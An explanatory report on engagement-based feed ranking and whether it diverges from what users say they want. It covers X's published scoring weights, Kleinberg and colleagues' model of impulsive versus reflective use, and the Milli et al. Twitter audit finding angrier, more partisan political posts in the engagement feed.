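# Engagement Ranking and What Users Say They Want: Evidence of a Proxy Diverging from Its Target

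## How engagement ranking works and what it is meant to measure

A social media feed is the list of posts a user sees on opening an app such as Facebook, TikTok or X (Twitter until July 2023). The simplest kind is reverse-chronological, showing recent posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. Most large platforms have switched from this to engagement-based ranking, in which they predict what each user will do with each post and order the feed mainly by those predictions. "Engagement" covers anything a user does with a post, including liking it, replying to it or lingering over it. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, date the switch to 2016 for Twitter and Instagram and to 2021 for Reddit.

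Engagement ranking assumes that users engage with the posts they want to see. Researchers can also ask users what they want to see, and their answers do not always match what they click on.

### From candidate posts to a score

X is the best-documented case, because it has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the "For You" feed through code that the company released in 2023 and updated in 2025. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest through models of the user's interests and past interactions. Machine-learning models then score the candidates. Filters, some before the scoring and some after, remove posts that are too old, already seen by the user or flagged for safety. The system then mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and other modules.

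The scoring step matters most here. For each candidate, the model estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The platform gives each action a weight. The score is the sum of weight times probability:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of action k and wₖ is its weight. As Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out, the two ingredients differ in kind. The probabilities are forecasts, which a model learns from past behaviour. The weights are a judgement by the platform about how much each kind of reaction should count.

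In 2023 Twitter weighted a reply at 13.5, a retweet at 1.0 and a like at 0.5. Those weights are now out of date, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. In a simplified, invented example that counts only likes and replies, post A is a friend's holiday photo and post B is a provocative remark about parking.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with 2023 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
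| Post A | 20% | 0.5% | 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.1675 |
| Post B | 3% | 2% | 0.5 × 0.03 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.285 |

Post B goes first, even though the user is ten times more likely to like A than to reply to B. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like, so one percentage point in the chance of a reply made up for 27 points in the chance of a like. The calculation doesn't depend on why the user would reply, so a reply written in irritation adds as much as one written in delight.

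### What X's code releases show

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that when Twitter published the 2023 formula, it became the first major platform to do so. Engineers adjust the weights often and store them separately from the code, so Twitter had to publish them separately. It had already changed the weights file once by the time Narayanan wrote.

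X released a new version of the system in January 2026; PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* dates the announcement to 20 January. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, now makes the predictions from the user's engagement history. X listed fifteen predicted actions in the accompanying notes. They include likes, replies and reposts, lingering on a post ("dwell"), and unfriendly actions such as blocking the author or reporting the post. The final score is still the sum of each action's probability multiplied by its weight, and the weights on unfriendly actions are negative. The release apparently left out the weights, as Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* noted at the time, so nobody outside the company could work through an example like the one above. An update in May kept the same formula, according to the notes from X (2026).

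X published the weights on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, and −234 for reporting a post. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability of an action, not a count of what people did. X added a note the next day to correct some readers who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The weight on reports is large mostly to compensate for their rarity, since a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like contributes +0.05 and the report about −0.023.

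With the August weights, the two invented posts swap places. A scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.125, and B scores 0.5 × 0.03 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.115. The predictions about the user are the same, and only the value the platform places on each action has changed. When Li and Gao applied the new weights in their own reconstruction of the 2023 ranking system, using posts about the 2024 US election, the order barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 means an identical order), so the swap in this example is not evidence that the new weights transformed the feed. The weights have probably changed again since. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, puts a like at 0.708 in late 2026, though this is one user's reading of the code.

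Real feeds also adjust the basic formula. In the August configuration, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author so that no one author fills the feed. Cunningham and colleagues note that ranking systems across the industry often have hundreds of such extra terms or adjustments. An "engagement-based" feed is therefore ranked mainly, but not entirely, by engagement, and a study that compares a live feed with an alternative tests the combined effect of engagement and these adjustments.

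### What engagement stands in for

Platforms do not usually describe clicks as the goal of ranking. In a 2019 post on the blog of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, Twitter said that its metrics and user surveys both showed greater satisfaction when the best tweets came first. It added that users of a ranked timeline had more conversations and were more likely to come back. These claims cover satisfaction, engagement and retention (whether users keep returning over weeks or months), which need not rise or fall together.

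Cunningham and colleagues offer a useful way to pull these apart. "The platform maximizes X" can refer to four levels:

- company-wide goals, such as revenue or the number of daily users
- goals for a team, which it checks over six to twelve months against users who did not get its new features
- the measurements that decide whether to launch a change, usually after a test of a week or two
- the predictions inside the ranking formula, such as the probability of a click

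A company can aim for retention while its ranking formula contains only short-term reactions. Choosing how to weight those reactions is partly guesswork. Platforms would like to know which weights produce the most long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to estimate them. Experiments can test only a few combinations of weights, and observational data mix up the effect of the ranking with differences between users. The researchers do find strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention compared with chronological ranking, though higher retention does not by itself show that users are getting what they want.

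A revealed preference is inferred from what a person does, while a stated preference is what the person says when asked. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes engagement ranking as optimizing for revealed preferences, because it treats engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it. The system measures and optimizes engagement as a proxy for its target, which is what users want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that tracks something well tends to track it worse once someone starts optimizing the measure. In a feed, this could happen in two ways. Replies may be a fair sign of interest among ordinary posts, but a system that searches thousands of posts for those most likely to get replies will also find ones that people answer out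 of annoyance. Authors who learn that replies bring an audience can also start writing to get replies.

Engagement is a practical proxy because it is "easy to measure," as the researcher Ziv Epstein says in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Platforms can record it continuously from every user without asking them anything, whereas a survey interrupts people and reaches only a small sample.

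### A gap is not yet a divergence

No proxy is perfect, so engagement probably won't match people's answers exactly. A mismatch between the two measures is a gap. Proxy divergence is the stronger claim that selecting posts by the proxy gives users less of the target than a stated baseline would. Suppose users say 50% of the posts in their reverse-chronological feed are worth their time, and the best possible selection would raise that to 80%.

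- Gap only: engagement ranking reaches 60%, which is short of the best but better than the baseline.
- Proxy divergence: engagement ranking reaches 40%, and users would have done better with the baseline.

Evidence that people click on things they do not value is enough to show that a feed could be better, but showing that optimizing for engagement has made it worse requires a baseline. The conclusion can change with the baseline chosen. A reverse-chronological feed is the usual choice because it reflects the user's own decisions about whom to follow, and because some platforms let users switch to it. It is not ideal, since it favours whoever posted last and leaves out good posts by accounts the user has never heard of.

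Many of the studies report their comparisons in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. For example, users might rate posts on a five-point scale, with an SD of 1.2 points in the reverse-chronological feed and an average rating 0.24 points lower in the engagement feed. The effect would be −0.24 / 1.2 = −0.2 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average post in the engagement feed would sit at about the 42nd percentile of the reverse-chronological feed. The two sets of ratings would still overlap heavily, and a random post from the reverse-chronological feed would be rated higher than a random post from the engagement feed about 56% of the time.

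By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels are rough, and a small average difference may matter more when it applies to every session of a heavy user. The meaning of an effect in SD also depends on which spread the researchers divided by. Milli and colleagues use the spread of outcomes in the reverse-chronological timeline. A study of political attitudes might use the spread of opinion across people, and its 0.2 SD would be a different quantity from 0.2 SD of post ratings.

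Measuring in standard deviations also shows why a weak proxy can still help. If engagement and ratings are linearly related with correlation r, posts 2 SD above average in predicted engagement will be, on average, 2r SD above average in ratings. With r at 0.2, that is a gain of 0.4 SD over a random pick from the candidates, even though the proxy misses most of what drives the ratings. The gain could be smaller, or vanish, if the relationship flattens or reverses among the posts with the highest predicted engagement, which are the ones a ranking system selects. This is Goodhart's concern again. The gain could also be smaller because the baseline may be better than a random pick, since people already choose whom to follow.

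### Why the question arises, and how to test it

Much writing on AI safety concerns systems that optimize too well for a measurable stand-in for what people want. Recommender systems are a popular example because they are already in use at enormous scale. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm built to maximize clicks can do so by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to predict, and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

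The example thus makes the argument about proxies depend on whether feeds cause a particular harm, political polarization, which researchers dispute. Polarization is also a poor test of a proxy. One feed could polarize people by giving them exactly what they ask for, if they ask for partisan posts, while another could waste their time on posts they dislike without changing their politics.

A more direct test compares what engagement ranking selects with what users say they want. Researchers collect the posts that the engagement feed and a reverse-chronological feed would each show a user at the same moment, then ask the user about each post. If users respond less favorably to the engagement feed's posts, that is evidence of proxy divergence, regardless of whether anyone's political attitudes changed.

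Milli and colleagues explain why it is essential to ask users about individual posts. A feed full of angry posts proves little, because the user may have chosen to follow angry accounts. Comparing it with the reverse-chronological feed addresses that objection, but the user may follow a mixed group of people, prefer their angrier posts, and have no setting with which to request them. In that case the ranking would be serving the user. Only the user's own view of the individual posts can distinguish that case from one in which the system promotes posts that people react to but would rather not see.

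## A model in which engagement rises while users get less of what they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which longer sessions don't always mean happier users. A platform in the model can track its users' behaviour, intend to serve them well, and still make its feed worse for them. Such a platform would have a reason to ask users about each post.

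The model starts with an example of overeating. A party guest sits next to a bowl of potato chips and eats nearly all of them. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

### Two selves and one session

The model splits the user into two decision-makers, a common device in behavioural economics. An impulsive self ("system 1") reacts to whatever is on the screen. A reflective self ("system 2") thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the user actually wants. The user sees one item after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

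- v, the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested
- W, what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else
- q, the "span": the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more
- p, the "moreishness": the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave

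A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. It loses interest with probability 1 − q after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each of these items is worth v − W more than the alternative. Moreishness makes no difference in this phase, because the user would continue without it.

The second phase begins when the reflective self has had enough. The user can now leave only after an item that fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W, since the user gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Adding the two phases gives:

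expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here means the reflective self's net gain from visiting compared with not visiting. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, with a realistic view of its own weakness. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away.

### A worked case

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9. The reflective self wants ten items on average and gains one unit from each. Now suppose the platform keeps finding content that is more moreish but otherwise the same.

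| p | Items wanted | Further items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| above 10/11 | none: the user quits | | 0 | 0 |

Session length would rise steadily and then suddenly collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this pattern to heavy users who announce one day that they are deleting their accounts.

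The session is longest exactly when the user's utility reaches zero, and this would also hold with other numbers. While the user still gains something from visiting, a little more moreishness lengthens the session without driving the user away. So if the platform can change only moreishness, maximizing session length leaves the user with no gain from visiting.

Whether this is proxy divergence again depends on the baseline. The engagement-maximizing feed leaves the user with 0 units instead of the 10 they would get at p = 0, but that is no worse than having no feed at all. The second result depends on the user having an accurate expectation of p. Someone who expected p to be 0.5 when it was really 0.95 would keep visiting and lose 9 units each time.

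### Why the platform can't tell

The average session can also grow from 10 items to 20 if p stays at 0 and the span rises from 0.9 to 0.95, so that people stay interested for longer. Utility is then 20 instead of 0. A platform that sees only the average session length cannot tell which of these changes it has made.

The full distribution of session lengths wouldn't show how much a visit is worth to the user either. The formula for length is symmetric in p and q, so swapping their values produces the same mix of short and long sessions. A feed with q = 0.9, p = 0.5 and v = 2 is worth 9 units per visit, while one with q = 0.5, p = 0.9 and v = 6 is worth 1, even though sessions average 11 items on both.

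This problem doesn't require a profit motive. The platform in the model tries to make its users as happy as possible. It can't observe happiness, so it relies on revealed preference and assumes that people stay longer when they get more from the feed. That would often be reasonable if the impulsive self never acted. A company that earned money from every item viewed would choose the same feed, and so would a volunteer whose browser plug-in re-ranked posts by the user's past activity. Kleinberg and colleagues don't deny that profit distorts real platforms, but they argue that removing it would leave this problem in place.

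Engagement can also be misleading when users don't act impulsively. Suppose p is 0 and someone wants to fix a tap. A short, clear video might have q = 0.5 and v = 6, which gives a session of 2 items and a utility of 10. A rambling series might have q = 0.9 and v = 1.5, which gives 10 items and a utility of 5. Ranking by session length would favour the series. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, an engagement-maximizing feed that falls short of the best feed must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item.

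### When longer sessions do mean happier users

The platform can't set p, q and v directly. It changes things it can observe, such as the topic or format of its posts, and these changes alter all three at once. The effect on users depends on which combinations of p, q and v the available content offers.

If better content mainly raises value and span, engagement and utility rise together. They also stay close if no content is very moreish and all content has roughly the same value. Suppose p never exceeds 0.05, the value per item stays within 0.05 of 2, and sessions on the best feed average ten items. Kleinberg and colleagues derive a bound showing that maximizing engagement then lowers the user's utility by at most about 1.1 units out of roughly 10.

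The mixed case seems more realistic, since a gripping video is often a good one too. If q = 0.9 and W = 1 as before, but value rises with moreishness so that v = 2 + p, utility climbs from 10 at p = 0 to a peak of about 14.7 at p = 0.68, where sessions average 12 items. It falls back to 10 at p = 0.9, with sessions of 19 items, and reaches zero near p = 0.95, with sessions of more than 29. Up to p = 0.9 the user is no worse off than at the start, so there is a gap but no divergence from that baseline. A platform could therefore be right to trust engagement for years before the same policy becomes a mistake.

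### How much weight the model can bear

Kleinberg and colleagues did not estimate p, q or v for any real feed. They show the conditions under which engagement can rise while users get less of what they want, but not how often this happens.

Several assumptions keep the algebra simple. Items are independent draws from the same pool, so the feed doesn't adapt during a session. Users don't change either, which rules out habit formation. The memoryless loss of interest matters less, because a version in which interest fades steadily gives qualitatively similar behaviour. The platform also measures only session length, while a real one such as X tracks many kinds of reaction. The extra signals help only if the company knows which ones reflect what users value.

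The most debatable assumption is that what users want on reflection is what they really want. A person who plans to watch two videos and watches twenty may have enjoyed the evening and feel guilty only out of convention. If so, the model's conflict is between two sets of preferences, and it is less obvious that the platform has failed its users.

Time is also not the only thing that temptation can distort. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model which item a person picks. Each item has an "enrichment" value, which is what the person wants to get out of it, and a "temptation" value, which is its immediate pull. The person picks the item with the highest weighted average of the two, and the choice always includes something outside the platform. Here is an invented example for a person who puts a weight of 0.25 on enrichment and 0.75 on temptation:

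| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Online gambling (outside option) | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Cat video | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |

If a platform recommends only the documentary, the person leaves to gamble. Recommending the science show gives an enrichment of 5, but adding the cat video lowers it to 1.

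Ranking by stated preferences can also backfire. Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users on a platform whose items were on average more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives off the platform. Ranking by clicks gave these users more enrichment than ranking by their ratings did, because it kept them away from the worse alternatives. When the alternatives were more enriching, ranking by either clicks or ratings mostly harmed users by keeping them on the platform. A method that accounted for both temptation and the alternatives did best throughout. It also did best in a test on real film ratings, but the researchers had to simulate the clicks and infer the temptation, so that test depends heavily on the model being right. They consider their results more relevant to YouTube and Netflix than to X or Facebook, where seeing a post and consuming it are nearly the same thing.

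Users can skip things they don't value and hope the algorithm learns. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the model to show when this works. The user decides whether to open an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. If tempting items hold someone for 20 minutes and worthwhile ones for 5, the user has to turn down more than three-quarters of the tempting ones before an engagement-maximizing algorithm gains more by showing the worthwhile ones. Each time they turn one down, they give up some enjoyment now for a better feed later. Shirali finds that only users who look far enough ahead will do this, and that the others end up adapting to the algorithm. A signal that deliberately takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, considerably reduces how far ahead users need to look.

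### What other data could separate the cases

The same three researchers and Jens Ludwig of the University of Chicago later named the general difficulty in *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023). They define an inversion problem as one where the goal involves a mental state, such as liking something, but the data record only behaviour. They compare it to sonar, where a submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to return, and converting that time into a distance requires knowing how sound travels through water. Similarly, inferring what people like from what they click on requires a theory of why people click. More data of the same kind will improve predictions of clicks but won't show how clicks relate to liking.

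Partial solutions to the inversion problem can still help. Search engines once had a simple version of it, because people tend to click results near the top of the page even when better ones are lower down. Eye-tracking studies measured this bias, and engineers could then correct for it.

The number of people who visit is a useful measure for feeds. Suppose users in the worked case differ in W, the value of their time elsewhere. At p = 0.5, users with W below about 1.82 visit. At p = 0.9, the cut-off falls to about 1.05. The average session among those who remain grows from 11 items to 19, but users with W between the two cut-offs leave. A platform that tracks both session length and the number of visitors would notice a problem well before all its users left.

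Another test is to insert breaks into the feed. If many people leave as soon as they reach a break, the content was probably keeping them there against their better judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item with low value, low moreishness and a high span, since it does nothing to satisfy the user's interest. Suppose a tenth of the items are breaks with a value and moreishness of 0 and a span of 1. At p = 0.9, sessions shrink from 19 items to about 15 and utility rises from 1 to 4.6. At p = 0, the same breaks lower utility from 10 to 8.9.

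Return visits may carry more information than anything within a session. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that every visit makes another one more likely for a while, through two separate effects. One comes from impulse and fades quickly, while the other comes from real usefulness and fades slowly. The rate at which a user returns at time t is then

λ(t) = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

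where μ is a base rate, the sum runs over past visits, and s is the time since each one. The α terms measure how moreish and how useful that visit was to the user, and the β terms are the speeds at which the two effects fade. With the speeds used in most of the simulations, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, the impulsive effect has dropped to 2% of its initial strength after one unit of time and the useful effect to 37%.

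Agarwal and colleagues, who worked at Meta, prove that the timing of visits is enough to recover both effects if the two speeds differ and certain other conditions hold. A platform could then rank by the useful part alone. In simulations, ranking this way achieved the highest possible utility, whereas ranking by a mixture of the two effects achieved about half as much once they conflicted even mildly.

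These results come from data generated by the model itself. The test that varied the speeds used about a million sessions for a single simulated user, far more than any person will produce, though a platform could pool similar users. The proof also requires that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before, which is hard to reconcile with a personalized feed. The method fails when both effects fade equally fast, as they might if compulsive use turns into a lasting habit. Maximizing the number of visits wouldn't avoid the problem, because a moreish enough feed can also keep people coming back.

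Surveys measure the missing quantity more directly. Many platforms already run them, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they wanted to stay. If the answer averages 10 items and actual sessions average 19, the difference, p/(1 − p), is 9, so p is 0.9. Platforms shouldn't aim for a difference of zero, since people who never visit also have no unwanted sessions. In the mixed case above, the best feed for the user still includes about two unwanted items per visit.

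A platform could learn more by comparing satisfaction reports between two versions of the feed, one with more engagement than the other, than by checking whether people report more satisfaction after longer sessions. The comparison by session length is easy to misread because people who stay longer have usually been interested for longer. In the worked case with p = 0.8, a 20-item session is worth about 8.2 units to the user on average and a 10-item session only 2.9, yet lowering p to zero would raise the average value of a visit from 6 to 10.

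The surveys don't have to be large. If a sample shows that one group of users regrets a certain kind of video and another group doesn't, a platform can apply the finding to millions of similar people, as Kleinberg et al. point out, provided the pattern stays stable. Surveys also have to draw more thoughtful responses than clicks do. Anwar and colleagues assume this in their model, where people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose it. If people rated posts as impulsively as they clicked on them, a survey would mostly repeat what the clicks had already shown.

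## The Twitter audit that asked users to rate each post

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues directly tested whether Twitter's engagement ranking showed users posts they wanted to see. They asked users about each post in both their engagement feed and their reverse-chronological feed. Overall, users wanted to see the posts in the engagement feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed, but they preferred the political posts in the chronological feed.

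Milli, Carroll and colleagues first reported the results in *Twitter's Algorithm* (2023), and the final version appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2025. The estimates grew a little between the two versions (the effect on expressed anger went from 0.40 to 0.47 standard deviations), but the main ones stayed in the same direction.

### Two feeds collected at the same moment

The researchers recruited American adults through CloudResearch Connect, a website where people take surveys for pay. Only people who followed 50 or more accounts and opened Twitter several times a week could take part. Each participant installed a Chrome extension that recorded the top ten posts of the engagement feed while an overlay hid the page. At the same time, the researchers requested from Twitter's servers the ten latest posts in the participant's reverse-chronological feed. They left out advertisements.

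On average, 2.35 of the ten posts appeared in both feeds. That left about 18 different posts per person, plus any posts that these quoted or replied to. A survey then presented all of them in random order, mixing the two feeds together. For each post, participants answered questions about:

- how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how much of each emotion the post made them feel, from "not at all" (0) to "extremely" (4)
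- whether the post concerned a political or social issue and, if so, which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right
- whether they wanted to see posts like it when they used Twitter (yes, indifferent or no)

The survey took about half an hour and paid $10. Participants could complete up to four rounds between 11 and 27 February, and 806 people contributed 1,730 pairs of feeds.

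Milli and colleagues preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They predicted that the engagement feed would contain more emotional, partisan and hostile posts, and listed whether users would want to see those posts as an open question. A few departures from the plan, such as stopping short of 2,000 pairs when the budget ran out, look harmless.

The main calculation is simple:

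effect in SD = average of (Eᵤ − Cᵤ) / SD of Cᵤ

Here Eᵤ is user u's average answer for the posts in the engagement feed, and Cᵤ is the same user's average for the reverse-chronological feed. Someone who took part four times counts no more than someone who took part once. To see whether chance could explain a difference, the researchers randomly swapped Eᵤ and Cᵤ within users many times and counted how often the swapped data produced a difference as large as the real one. They tested 26 outcomes, enough for one or two to pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, but the significant results remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

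The SD in this formula is the spread of users' averages, not of single posts. Averages vary less than single posts, so dividing by their spread gives a larger number. For expressed anger, users' averages have an SD of about 0.40 points, while the published distribution of answers implies about 0.89 for single posts. An effect of 0.47 SD on the researchers' scale is therefore about 0.21 SD measured against the variation between single posts.

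### What a list of followed accounts can't show

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compared the posts Twitter showed users with those published by the accounts they followed, without asking the users anything. In early 2023, the researchers recorded the posts displayed on the screens of 463 volunteers, most of them French. About 2.2% of the posts published by the followed accounts were toxic, meaning that they contained insults, threats or obscenities. The proportion on the volunteers' screens was 49% higher, or roughly 3.3%. Toxic posts also drew more than twice as many likes and replies per view as other posts, which the researchers suggest is why the ranking favoured them.

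Comparing the engagement feed with users' follow lists can't show whether users enjoy the unpleasant posts. Suppose a football journalist mostly posts team line-ups and occasionally ridicules a rival manager. One fan follows the journalist for the ridicule, but Twitter doesn't let users follow only those posts. Another follows for the line-ups and replies to the ridicule in irritation. If the engagement feed moves the ridicule to the top for both fans, it departs from their follow lists in the same way, even though only the first fan likes the change.

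The question about each post distinguishes the two fans, because the first would answer yes and the second no. Milli and colleagues note that Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed, so there was little doubt that it did well on engagement. It was less clear whether users would also answer yes more often about the posts it showed them.

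Research on YouTube had already shown why the distinction matters. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions and links on other sites, although many people had suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there.

### Angrier and more partisan posts

Posts in the engagement feed were 0.47 SD angrier than those in the reverse-chronological feed. Users saw at least slight anger in 26% of posts in the engagement feed, compared with 18% in the reverse-chronological feed. Among political posts, the figures were 62% and 52%. The people whose posts the engagement feed showed also seemed sadder (+0.22 SD) and more anxious (+0.23 SD), but no happier.

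Partisanship and out-group animosity were each 0.24 SD higher in the engagement feed. Partisanship here means a post's distance from the political centre, and out-group animosity means hostility towards the other political side. Non-political posts count as zero on both measures, so the effects combine how many posts were political with how partisan or hostile those posts were. Averaged over users, hostile posts made up 8.5% of the reverse-chronological feed and 11.6% of the engagement feed. Among political posts only, the hostile share rose from 37% to 44%.

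Users also felt worse about the other political side after reading a post from the engagement feed than after reading one from the reverse-chronological feed (−0.17 SD), and slightly better about their own side (+0.08 SD). On the original scale, where −2 means "much worse" and +2 "much better", the average feeling towards the other side was −0.15 for the engagement feed and −0.11 for the chronological feed. Both left-leaning users (−0.16 SD) and right-leaning users (−0.20 SD) felt worse about the other side, but the better feeling towards one's own side was clear only among right-leaning users. Users gave these answers immediately after reading each post, so the answers don't measure whether political attitudes changed for longer.

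Platforms test ranking changes partly by whether people come back, so Milli and colleagues expected the engagement feed to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Readers did feel happier (+0.12 SD), but they also felt angrier (+0.27 SD), more anxious (+0.12 SD) and slightly sadder (+0.09 SD).

Users might have misjudged other people's tone or politics, so the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the posts. It returned usable labels for about 25,000 of the 28,301 different posts. With these labels, the effects on partisanship and hostility were similar (+0.19 and +0.25 SD), and the effect on anger was a little larger (+0.55 SD). GPT-4 was given only the text, without images or linked pages, but its labels weren't influenced by a user's own politics or choice of whom to follow. The finding that the engagement feed was angrier therefore doesn't depend on how users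 read the posts.

### Which posts users wanted to see

None of this makes the engagement feed a bad one, if users want angry posts. Milli and colleagues report how users answered the question about wanting to see posts like each one:

| | Yes | Indifferent | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts, reverse-chronological feed | 62.6% | 24.0% | 13.4% |
| All posts, engagement feed | 64.8% | 21.9% | 13.3% |
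| Political posts, reverse-chronological feed | 59.8% | 24.0% | 16.2% |
| Political posts, engagement feed | 55.7% | 22.4% | 22.0% |

Overall, the engagement feed did slightly better (+0.06 SD). The two feeds contained almost the same share of unwanted posts, but the engagement feed had about two more wanted posts per hundred. That is a small improvement for a system Twitter built to choose posts for each user.

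Political posts in the engagement feed did worse than political posts in the reverse-chronological feed (−0.18 SD). This comparison covers only users who had at least one political post in each feed in the same round, and about 30% of participants' feeds contained none. Users decided which posts were political.

Subtracting the political posts from the totals gives the ratings for non-political posts. In the first version of the paper, political posts made up about 22% of the reverse-chronological feed and 24% of the engagement feed. If those shares are right, users wanted to see about 68% of the non-political posts in the engagement feed and 63% of those in the reverse-chronological feed. Per hundred posts, the engagement feed had about 1.7 more unwanted political posts than the reverse-chronological feed (5.2 versus 3.5) and about 1.8 fewer unwanted non-political posts (8.1 versus 9.9),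 so the total number of unwanted posts was about the same in both.

The study found that engagement diverged from users' stated preferences only for political content. For everything else, and for the feed as a whole, selecting by engagement gave users at least as much of what they said they wanted as the baseline did. Someone who used Twitter for sport or jokes would probably have been better off with the engagement feed.

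Milli and colleagues suggest that users liked the engagement feed's political posts less because of their anger and hostility, and cite survey evidence that Americans don't think platforms should amplify such content. But the feeds also differed in whose political posts they showed. Among left-leaning users, who made up 77% of the sample, right-leaning posts accounted for 16% of the political posts in the engagement feed and only 8% in the reverse-chronological one. For right-leaning users, the share of left-leaning posts was 21% in both. Some of the lower ratings may therefore come from users who didn't want to see posts from the other side, whatever their tone.

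### Re-ranking by stated preference

The researchers also used the survey answers to build a third feed. They scored each post 1 if the user had answered yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, then took the ten highest-scoring posts from the pool of about twenty, breaking ties at random. This analysis was exploratory, meaning it was not preregistered.

They also tried a variant that subtracted half a point from any post expressing out-group animosity. A hostile post the user wanted to see then scored 0.5, still above a post the user was indifferent to, so the penalty only changed the order of posts that had received the same answer. The table gives the difference between each feed and the reverse-chronological one, in standard deviations.

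| | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference with tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Feeling towards the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |

The stated-preference feed was much less angry and partisan than the engagement feed, though still slightly more so than the reverse-chronological one. Part of the improvement would have occurred without the users' answers, because half the pool came from the reverse-chronological feed. Ten posts picked at random from the pool would have scored about midway between the two original feeds, at roughly +0.24 SD for anger. The users' answers account for the rest of the drop, from about +0.24 to +0.11.

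The stated-preference feed's improvement also came mostly from having fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed, appearing in 34% of political posts in the engagement feed and 33% in the stated-preference feed. Accordingly, Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between these two feeds in how readers felt about either side.

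This complicates the idea that people click on partisan content on impulse and would choose something more balanced on reflection. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with Facebook research by Amanda Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced users' exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli's team suggests that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate choice. If so, a feed that serves its users better could also be more one-sided.

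The tie-breaking variant shows that this trade-off is sometimes avoidable. It halved the share of political posts attacking the other side, to 17%, and users wanted its posts just as much. Ties were common because the pool held about 18 posts and users wanted nearly two-thirds of them, so a typical user had more wanted posts than the ten places could hold. The researchers could therefore drop the hostile ones without lowering stated preference. That was the researchers' own choice, and users had said they wanted those posts too.

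The re-ranking also measures how far engagement ranking fell short. On the scale from −1 to 1, the average post scored 0.51 in the reverse-chronological feed, 0.53 in the engagement feed and 0.89 in the stated-preference feed. Engagement ranking thus achieved about a twentieth of the improvement over the reverse-chronological feed that was possible with the pool of posts.

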